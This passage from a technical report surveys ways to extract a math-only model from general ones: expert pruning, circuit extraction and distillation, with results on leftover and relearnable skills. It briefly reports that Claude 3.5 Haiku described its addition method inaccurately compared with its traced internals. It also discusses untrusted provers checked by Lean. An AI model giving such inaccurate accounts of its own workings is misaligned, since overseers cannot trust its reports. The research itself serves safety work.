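| FinanceIQ (finance) | 82.10 | 58.20 | 71% | 58% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 70.91 | 46.91 | 66% | 48% |
| USMLE (medical licensing) | 92.66 | 46.43 | 50% | 32% |
| AgentBench-OS (operating a computer) | 40.51 | 3.47 | 9% | – |

If the medical test had five options, its corrected share would be 36 percent.

Keeping only the mathematical experts does narrow the model, whereas calibrating the dense models on mathematics left their commonsense accuracy about the same. But the result is still far from a math-only model. It is nearly as good at programming as the complete DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model from the same company that scores 48.50 on LiveCodeBench. It also keeps about half of the original's ability in graduate-level science, and science includes some of the knowledge that a harmless prover should lack.

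Halving the number of experts does not in itself make a model narrow, so the losses depend on which experts are removed. When Dong and colleagues averaged the expert scores from six domains and kept the top 128 (half of the experts), the resulting model retained 91 percent of the original's average over eight tests. It scored 91.20 on the medical exam and 34.17 on the computer tasks.

Nobody has reported how the 64-expert math version performs outside mathematics. It is the more interesting candidate because it keeps most of the contest score with half as many experts, leaving fewer that could retain other skills.

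### Lost skill or broken output

The score on computer tasks fell the most, to a twelfth of the original. One likely reason is that each task takes several commands in a row, and one bad command can ruin it. Over eight steps, the whole drop would be explained if the chance of success at each step fell to 74 percent of what it was, which is close to the share of programming ability the math version kept. The calibration text also contained nothing like an exchange with a computer, so experts that keep the model to the required command format may have scored low and been removed. The version pruned for programming supports this explanation, since it kept nearly all its LiveCodeBench score but scored only 15.97 on the computer tasks.

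If this is right, much of the skill that seems lost may still be in the model, and a few examples of the format might bring it back. A low score alone can't show whether the skill is gone, even after correcting for guessing, because a model that fails to produce an answer scores zero, while one that guesses would score 25.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's other scores seem to reflect broken output. With 64 randomly chosen experts, it scored exactly 0 on the medical exam, lower than guessing would score. Even with 64 experts chosen for medicine, it scored only 26.63, whereas DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 84.57 when pruned the same way. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruned reasoning models keep their knowledge of a domain but lose the ability to write at length. The math version's 46.43 on the same exam may therefore understate how much medical knowledge it retains.

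Wang, Xu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Specialization*, 2026) recorded missing answers separately from wrong ones in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model. They switched off a handful of heavily used experts in a single layer and gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Correct answers fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the layer. Wrong answers stayed between 52 and 59 percent, while missing answers rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. On the questions it did answer, the damaged model was right only 5 to 19 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that had only forgotten facts should do no worse than chance, so switching off the experts had damaged its ability to answer questions.

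A better test would not require the model to generate text. Lasby and colleagues point out that researchers often run multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. If a math version did well on medicine in this kind of test but badly when it had to write its answers, it would still have the medical knowledge. Dong and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

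### What the calibration text changes

Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 to 128 experts with several kinds of calibration text and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Problems with the model's full solutions | 79.17 |
| The model's solutions alone | 77.33 |
| Problems with the model's correct answers | 75.33 |
| Problems alone | 66.00 |
| Mathematical text of the kind used in pre-training | 29.33 |
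| General web text | 0.00 |

The model's own reasoning matters when choosing what to keep, as it did for the dense reasoning models of Lucas and colleagues. Ordinary mathematical text works surprisingly badly, apparently because reading about mathematics uses different experts from solving problems. A few examples are enough, though. In a separate test with programming problems, five examples identified more than 90 percent of the experts that a larger sample selected.

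Calibrating on web text does not always cause a collapse. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and tested it on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems. The pruned model scored 40.8 percent when calibrated on competition mathematics and 38.9 percent when calibrated on web text. But MathQA doesn't require pages of reasoning. It is also a poor measure of how much mathematics the deleted experts held, because both pruned versions beat the unpruned model, which scored 36.5 percent.

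The most recent model compared this way is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 30 percent of its experts, calibrating on either mathematics alone or web text. The scores are in percent.

| Test | Calibrated on mathematics | Calibrated on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 56.0 | 29.7 |
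| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| A version of MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.0 | 28.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 26.4 | 52.4 |

Mathematical calibration nearly doubled the score on hard problems but made no difference on easy ones, which may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier results. It lowered the general knowledge score by only about two points, so the model is still a general one at this level of pruning. Scores on the two programming tests moved in opposite directions by more than 25 points each, so at least one of them probably reflects something other than programming ability, such as whether the model writes its code in the expected form.

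### Choosing experts as a set

EASY-EP scores each expert separately. If two experts do nearly the same job, both can score high, and EASY-EP can keep them while deleting a less active expert that does a unique job. Newer methods try to choose a set of experts that work well together.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, add one expert at a time. Let R be the part of the layer's output that the experts chosen so far fail to reproduce, and V the contribution of a candidate. Adding the candidate reduces the squared error by

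‖R‖² − ‖R − V‖² = 2⟨R, V⟩ − ‖V‖²

where ⟨R, V⟩ is large when V points in the direction of what is missing. After each choice the method recalculates R, so a near-copy of an expert already in the set gains little. With mathematical calibration and half its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 89.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 89.1 for the full model. EASY-EP reached 88.8 in the same test, so grade-school problems hardly distinguish the methods.

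Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give every expert an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They tune all the weights in a layer together until the layer's output on mathematical text is as close as possible to the original, then keep the experts with the highest weights. Finally, they train the remaining experts to reproduce the full layer's output on the same text, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts per layer and scores 97.60 with all of them. REAP, by Lasby and colleagues, averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens that use it, so that rarely used but important experts aren't at a disadvantage.

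| Experts kept per layer | EASY-EP | REAP | New method, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.20 | 96.07 | 96.47 |
| 48 | 93.20 | 93.60 | 96.13 |
| 32 | 71.33 | 84.07 | 94.67 |

Keeping a quarter of the experts thus preserves 97 percent of the score. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did not keep fewer because performance then dropped substantially. The training step is also promising as recovery training for a math-only model, since it uses only mathematical problems and the model's correct solutions.

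The researchers tested each of these smaller models only on the skill they had pruned it for, so what the math versions can do outside mathematics is still unknown. Much of the field regards a loss of other skills as a defect. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, groups experts by what they do and keeps a representative of each group so that the pruned model still works in other domains. A team extracting a math-only model would want to remove those other skills, but none of these methods gives an expert a lower score for being useful in biology or programming.

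### What expert pruning leaves in place

All these methods delete only routed experts, which a router can select or skip. They leave the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the attention heads unchanged. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. GLM-4.5-Air has one in each mixture-of-experts layer, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did not change these.

These parts contain a small share of the parameters, but every token passes through them. A math model made this way therefore keeps the full model's vocabulary and the attention heads that relate words to one another in every language and subject. This helps it read problems in English, but it also leaves much of the general model intact for anyone who wants to restore another skill. Researchers have not yet run a relearning test on a model pruned like this. Pruning the attention heads as well would require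 the methods used for dense models and bring the same difficulties.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

Dong and colleagues argue that large models have experts for particular domains. In DeepSeek-R1, the 16 experts per layer with the highest gate values for mathematics, science and programming were largely different, especially in the middle and later layers. The top 128, half of the experts in each layer, overlapped more, but two random halves would share 50 percent by chance. Across four sets of math contest problems, the overlap was above 84 percent.

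The strongest evidence that some experts matter more to one subject than to others comes from deleting them. Removing the experts that were in the top 128 for mathematics but not for science or programming lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 77.08 to 67.33. The science score dropped by less than two points, and the programming score rose slightly. Removing the science-only experts lowered the science score from 70.91 to 59.09 but did not lower the mathematics score.

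The same experiment shows why extraction is hard. Without any of its math-only experts, the model kept 87 percent of its AIME score. Most of its mathematical ability must depend on experts that also rank highly for science or programming, or on the parts of the model that pruning leaves unchanged. A math version has to keep those experts, so it keeps other skills too.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report an extreme form of this sharing in three smaller models. A "standing committee" of two to five routed experts per layer dominated in nearly every subject, from mathematics to law, and received up to 70 percent of the total gate weight. Such a committee appeared even in a model that already had shared experts. However, they normally measured routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way regardless of subject, so this measurement probably exaggerates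 how much the subjects share experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick have a more fundamental objection to the idea of subject experts. Because a router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must get similar experts. Any specialisation therefore comes from how the model represents text, and there is no reason for this to follow human categories. To test whether it does, they ran 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 HMMT problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different reasoning models shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by a single reasoning model.

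The routing also changed between reading and writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts until the model began to write its answer. This fits the finding that EASY-EP works much worse when calibrated only on problems, and it is a good reason to calibrate on solutions written by the model being pruned.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The 60 percent figure is the number of experts that both solutions used, divided by the number that either used. If the two solutions used equally many experts, each shared 75 percent of its experts with the other, which is not far below the 84 percent that Dong and colleagues found after averaging over 25 problems. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also accept that different collections of text, such as mathematical text and general web text, tend to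 use different experts. Averages over such collections are enough to choose a half of the experts that works well for mathematics, but they are weak evidence that this half contains little else. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick would not expect routing to match human categories unless developers train for it explicitly, as EMO's developers did with a model whose experts are meant to be separable.

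## Extracting a circuit that does mathematics

Circuit extraction, unlike pruning and expert selection, starts with one narrow behaviour and keeps only the connections that produce it. A few of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a page. However, the mathematical ones only do simple arithmetic, and nobody has a method for getting from them to a model that proves theorems.

### How researchers find a circuit

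A researcher must first express the behaviour as a choice between known answers. For example, a Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, so the researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to a double and a single mark. The researcher then scores or masks the model's parts, keeps the smallest set that still gives the right answer the higher probability, and tests that set on new examples.

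Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, give formulas for the two standard tests of a set of parts S:

sufficiency = Q(only S active) / Q(everything active)

necessity drop = Q(everything active) − Q(S switched off)

Here Q is the average margin on the task, where the margin is the logit of the right answer (its raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities) minus the logit of the wrong one.

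Suppose the full model's margin is 4.0. If the margin is 3.6 with only S active, S is 90 percent sufficient. If the margin is 3.0 with S switched off, the necessity drop is only 1.0, so other parts of the model can produce much of the margin without S. This doesn't matter for extraction, which needs only a sufficient set. It does matter to a researcher who wants to explain the model, because the model may normally rely on those other parts.

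Circuit researchers usually ablate a part of a model by replacing its output with its average output rather than with zero, because later layers may depend on that average. The replacement doesn't change with the input, so a standalone circuit can store it as a constant and leave out the part.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, which makes circuits large and tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with very few connections on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

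They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to choose the quotation mark that closes a string, and another is to choose whether one bracket or two closes a list. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. An optimiser chose the switch settings to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, the optimiser used the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right token (e^−0.15).

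The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. They also passed the necessity test, since performance collapsed when the researchers switched off only the circuit. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

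None of the 20 tasks is mathematical, and the method is hard to scale. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best general ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and DeepSeek-R1 is thousands of times larger than that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the same two obstacles a year later.

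### Getting circuits out of existing models

Training a strong mathematical model this way is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that convert between the two models' activations at each layer. Training penalises changes in the predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

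To test the bridges, the researchers changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a string with a single mark rose steeply, even though the string had opened with a double mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges make a dense model easier to study, but they don't extract anything from it. The sparse partner could run alone, but it is a newly trained imitation that takes the same large amount of compute to run.

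Yan and colleagues avoid training a second model by replacing a dense weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse matrices. Column i of A and row i of B together form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can keep or ablate each unit separately. This worked on a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model with 27 billion parameters. But the rest of the model stayed in place, so a circuit found this way is sufficient only in combination with it.

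GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, is the only model in which they replaced every attention and MLP matrix. The approximation errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the loss on ordinary text was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same loss as an equally sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. The method therefore produces sparse circuits with much less training, but so far only from a model far too weak for serious mathematics.

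### How language models add

The best-understood mathematical circuits in ordinary models are for simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer shifted. Only a few attention heads mattered. These heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

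To measure how much of the behaviour this circuit explains, they used a score called faithfulness:

F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(full model) − N(nothing))

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every part is at its average. The circuit's average score over the four basic operations was 0.96. This is not the share of problems it gets right, because a correct answer can have 96 percent of the highest logit and still rank below another number. The researchers tested the circuit only on problems that the full model gets right.

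In each of the later layers, 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer, are enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Each rule slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs an answer such as 158 because many rules raise its logit. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. It didn't fall further because the other rules still applied.

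The full circuit is larger than 200 neurons per layer, because it also includes the attention heads and at least the first layer's whole MLP. The frozen outputs are averages over arithmetic prompts, so they already contain the information that the input is a sum, and the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced its computations through a replacement network of 30 million features, units that imitate the model's MLPs and often correspond to recognisable concepts. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

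The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active outside arithmetic exercises, where it helped predict the end time of an astronomical measurement, the next entry in a table of costs, and the year of an academic citation. For example, the journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so its volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. An extracted adder would therefore include part of the mechanism for dating citations, which is harmless but shows how widely a model reuses its parts.

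A team could not extract and run these traces, because the replacement network uses the original model's attention patterns and needs correction terms for whatever the features miss. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the same type of replacement network on a toy logic problem with a known solution, and finds that the network can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, is more useful for extraction because it traces circuits using a model's own MLP neurons, which a team can keep or delete, unlike features in a replacement network.

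### Why equal test scores can mislead

Even a real, runnable circuit may have learned the wrong thing. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) showed this in *The Heuristic Core* with BERT, an older and much smaller model. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then made twelve subnetworks from it, each by pruning half of its parts with a different random seed. All twelve came within 3 percentage points of the full model on the ordinary test.

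The researchers also used a harder test, in which the two sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". Subnetworks scored from 4.1 to 50.2 percent on sentences of this type. The one that scored 50.2 percent got only 19.5 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, while another scored 18.0 percent on the first type and 41.4 percent on the second. With 70 percent of the parts removed, subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 percent on the ordinary test but failed almost completely on the harder ones.

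All the subnetworks shared nine attention heads, several of which match repeated words. Switching off three of them in the full model cut accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7 to 3.6 percent, while ordinary accuracy only fell from 83.3 to 80.4 percent. The harder skill of handling swapped sentences evidently uses the word-matching shortcut and adds more heads to it. A search for the smallest set of heads that passes an ordinary test will tend to keep the shortcut and discard the additions. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may behave differently.

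The same thing happens in weight-sparse models, according to *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the work by Gao and colleagues. In one task, the model reads a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" and must continue with "him" to match the first name. The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender sentences.

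The replication also includes a nonsense task, in which the model must write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The circuit for the normal pronoun task has about 10 nodes. The original model had presumably never learned such a rule, so choosing which parts to switch off is a kind of training that can create a skill as well as isolate one.

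A math-only model would be fine doing mathematics in a new way, as long as it worked. The danger is that the circuit could pass on problems like those used to select it and fail on others. A commenter on the replication suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. A circuit that works only because the missing parts happen to cancel out would fail under this change.

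### From one sum to a proof

A prover needs many behaviours, and each one adds components to the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues treat the four arithmetic operations as four circuits because roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. If the same share holds for all 3,200 of an operation's neurons (200 in each of 16 layers), the four operations together need between 7,500 and 9,300 neurons, or 2.4 to 2.9 times as many as one operation. If every further behaviour added new neurons at the same rate, about 150 behaviours would use every neuron in those layers. The rate presumably falls as circuits share more components, but nobody has measured how fast.

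Many of the behaviours would also be hard to isolate, because circuit discovery requires a known right answer to compare with a wrong one. A proof can continue in many valid ways, and the best next step may be a lemma that no one has thought of. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

Some mechanism also has to select which circuit to use. In the citation example, the model must recognise that the text requires an addition and identify which numbers to add before the addition features can help. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future research, but they found part of the answer for "(4 + 5) * 3". The features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result. Much of the difficulty of a long proof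 lies in such decisions about what to do next.

Small errors would also add up. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability pⁿ. If p is 86 percent, which corresponds to the target loss of Gao and colleagues, a 50-step proof would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. With p at 99.9 percent, a 1,000-step proof would succeed 37 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding more connections.

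A proof checker helps a great deal here. If Lean checks every step and the prover can retry after a mistake, a 50-step proof with an 86 percent chance of getting each step right takes about 58 tries on average. But Lean only confirms that a step is valid. A circuit that is bad at planning a proof could produce valid steps indefinitely without getting closer to the theorem.

### What a union of circuits could do besides mathematics

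A single circuit should have almost no residual capability. When everything outside the addition circuit is held constant, the input can affect the output only through that circuit. Nobody has joined hundreds of circuits and tested the result on other subjects, so the residual capability of a large union can only be inferred.

Some parts that a prover needs are also useful elsewhere. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value, and a second head later uses the name to find that value. A prover would need something similar to track what x stands for, as would any program that writes or attacks software. Parts can also have functions that the mathematical tests don't reveal. As *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes,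 earlier research found that one component can do different things on different kinds of input.

The union of mathematical circuits would probably lose factual knowledge first, since neurons that only supply facts about chemistry would not be in any of the circuits. It would do badly on a chemistry exam but might still reason well about chemistry if a user put the facts in the prompt. The more behaviours the union covers, the closer it comes to the general model in size and ability.

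### What a readable circuit adds to a safety argument

A person who understands a small circuit can predict how it will behave on untested inputs. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit that counts nested brackets. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

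A model's explanation of how it works can be wrong, so researchers also need to examine its internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as taught in schools, but their trace had shown a quite different method.

Extraction also removes one obstacle to a safety argument based on circuits. Normally the argument fails if the circuit differs from what the model does. After extraction, the circuit is the entire system, so an explanation only has to be true of the circuit. It still has to hold for every input the system might receive, including hostile ones.

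Size alone could support such an argument. Ten thousand connections, with their positions, take up a few tens of kilobytes, about as much as a short story, so a circuit that small can't contain much of a chemistry textbook. But ten million connections could store many books, and a prover would probably need far more connections than that.

Reading a circuit also takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple. Even so, the four main components for closing strings had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only 9 of them. For counting brackets, six channels had 283 connections, and the parts left out of the researchers' simplified account had another 1,217. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such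 as deception. This might provide some internal evidence for a safety argument about a math-only model that is too large to read in full.

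## Distilling mathematical skill into a small model

Distillation trains a separate student model of any size or design. A developer can start it from random weights, so it inherits no part of the general model directly. In practice, the strongest small provers start from general pretrained models, and that starting point largely determines how much non-mathematical ability they keep. The other main choices are what the teacher's outputs contain and whether the student imitates them or learns from rewards.

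### Imitation and reward

In standard distillation, the student and the teacher read the same text, and the loss compares the probabilities they give to the next token. This loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v) · log(T(v) / S(v))

T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two distributions match exactly. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.7 · log(1.4) + 0.2 · log(0.67) + 0.1 · log(0.5), or about 0.085. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average loss over all positions in the text.

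Many developers train the student on text that the teacher has written, with a loss of −log S(v) for each token v. Its average over everything the teacher might write equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the same student minimizes both. The student sees only one token at each position instead of the teacher's full set of probabilities, so it needs more text. But developers can filter the text first, and they don't need access to the teacher's probabilities.

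In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own attempts instead of imitating existing solutions. A checker or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Lean can grade formal proofs. Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed, so the student is usually trained by imitation first.

### How the starting weights affect what remains

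The clearest evidence on starting weights comes from an experiment with an ideal teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English half, as a data-filtered reference model for Korean. They then distilled this English-only model into two students, the bilingual model and one that started from random weights.

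Both students learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English, so both behaved like models that had never learned Korean. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, tried several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher. The result was the same when the researchers tried to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

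The two students had almost the same residual capability but very different recoverable capability, a difference that testing their outputs alone would not have revealed. Fine-tuning a general model until it behaves like a math-only model may therefore leave most of its other abilities in the weights.

A perfect teacher is rarely available, since making one means retraining on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore also used teachers that still had the unwanted skill but had undergone ordinary unlearning. Distilling such a teacher into a student with random weights made the removal much harder to reverse, in some cases almost as hard as for the reference model. How well the student resisted relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80 percent accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3 percent on the unwanted ones.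 Another method left its teacher with 62 and 6.8 percent, and that teacher's student relearned the unwanted skill more easily.

To make a math-only model this way, a team would need a teacher that had unlearned nearly everything except mathematics. A simpler option is to keep the teacher general and distill it into a fresh student using only mathematical text. The student would never train on the teacher's answers about chemistry, but it would still learn whatever English, programming and physics the mathematical text contains. Lee and colleagues did not test this option, because they always distilled on text that covered both the wanted and the unwanted skill.

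### A cheaper alternative to a fresh start

Training a student from random weights is expensive. UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs", saves some of the cost by damaging a copy of the teacher and then repairing it. Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning. Next they make a student with the weights

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

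where θ_suppressed is the weights of the suppressed model, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α is between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. Finally they distill the suppressed model into this student until it recovers at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill, or until they have used all the training text once.

The student is an exact copy of the suppressed model when α = 0 and a completely new network when α = 1 and β = 1. The researchers mostly used β = 0.1. At that setting, with α = 0.6, a weight of 2.0 combined with a noise value of −1.0 becomes 0.4 · 2.0 + 0.6 · 0.1 · (−1.0) = 0.74. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and the experiments confirmed that α matters much more than β.

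More damage made relearning harder but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before it helped meaningfully. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

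UNDO was less impressive on a real general model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original pretraining corpus.

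UNDO also requires the student to have the same size and shape as the teacher, because it mixes the teacher's own weights with noise. A team that wants a small math-only model would have to shrink the model in a separate step or start from a small general model.

### What today's small provers start from

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to write olympiad-level proofs in ordinary mathematical English. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Alibaba's general reasoning model, and first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. They then trained it on olympiad problems, with another language model grading each attempt against a marking scheme. They also trained it to work in rounds, summarising its progress after each one. QED-Nano scores 40 percent on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style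 proof problems, and 57 percent when it can use up to two million tokens per problem. The higher score is close to that of Gemini 3 Pro, a strong commercial model at the time. But Lean cannot check proofs in English, so QED-Nano lacks the automatic verification that makes an untrusted prover useful.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds its small prover from Qwen3-4B and trains it to write proofs in Lean. The model first learned to imitate about 800,000 proofs that Lean had accepted, most of them written by a 32-billion-parameter prover. After some reinforcement learning, it wrote roughly two million more proofs for altered versions of the same problems and trained on those. It solves 86.1 percent of the 244 high-school competition problems in the MiniF2F test set when it gets 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, about 167 times as large, solves 82.4 percent.

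Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking are both general models. The mathematical training builds on what they had already learned about chemistry, programming and much else, and does not aim to remove that knowledge. The knowledge will probably remain, since the first student of Lee and colleagues kept its Korean even when trained to behave as if it had none. A developer can therefore make a general model much better at proofs without coming much closer to a math-only model.

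*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) comes closer. It trains a one-billion-parameter network from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs, and finally on attempts at about 97,000 problems that Lean could check. The network solves 50.8 percent of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each.

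| | QED-Nano | Pythagoras-Prover, small version | NanoProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| Starting weights | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B | Random |
| Source of rewards | A language model | Lean | Lean |
| Output | Proofs in English | Complete Lean proofs | Single Lean steps, which a search combines |
| Score | 40% on IMO-ProofBench | 86.1% on MiniF2F, 32 attempts | 50.8% on MiniF2F, 16 attempts |

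The two MiniF2F scores are not strictly comparable because the systems made different numbers of attempts, and an attempt means something different for each. Pythagoras-Prover writes a complete proof, which Lean then checks. NanoProof runs a tree search with 512 rounds, typically proposing up to six next steps per round, and Lean immediately rejects the invalid ones. A single NanoProof attempt can therefore involve about 3,000 candidate steps. The groups also used different versions of Lean and of the test problems, some of which had contained errors. Leang and colleagues removed problems from their own training data that overlapped with the tests, but they could not do the same for the text Alibaba had used to train Qwen.

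These differences probably don't explain a gap of 35 points. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of broad pretraining, because NanoProof is also smaller and used far less computation. Its supervised training took about 16 hours on four graphics processors. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the general model behind a comparable open prover takes about a thousand times as much computation as their whole pipeline.

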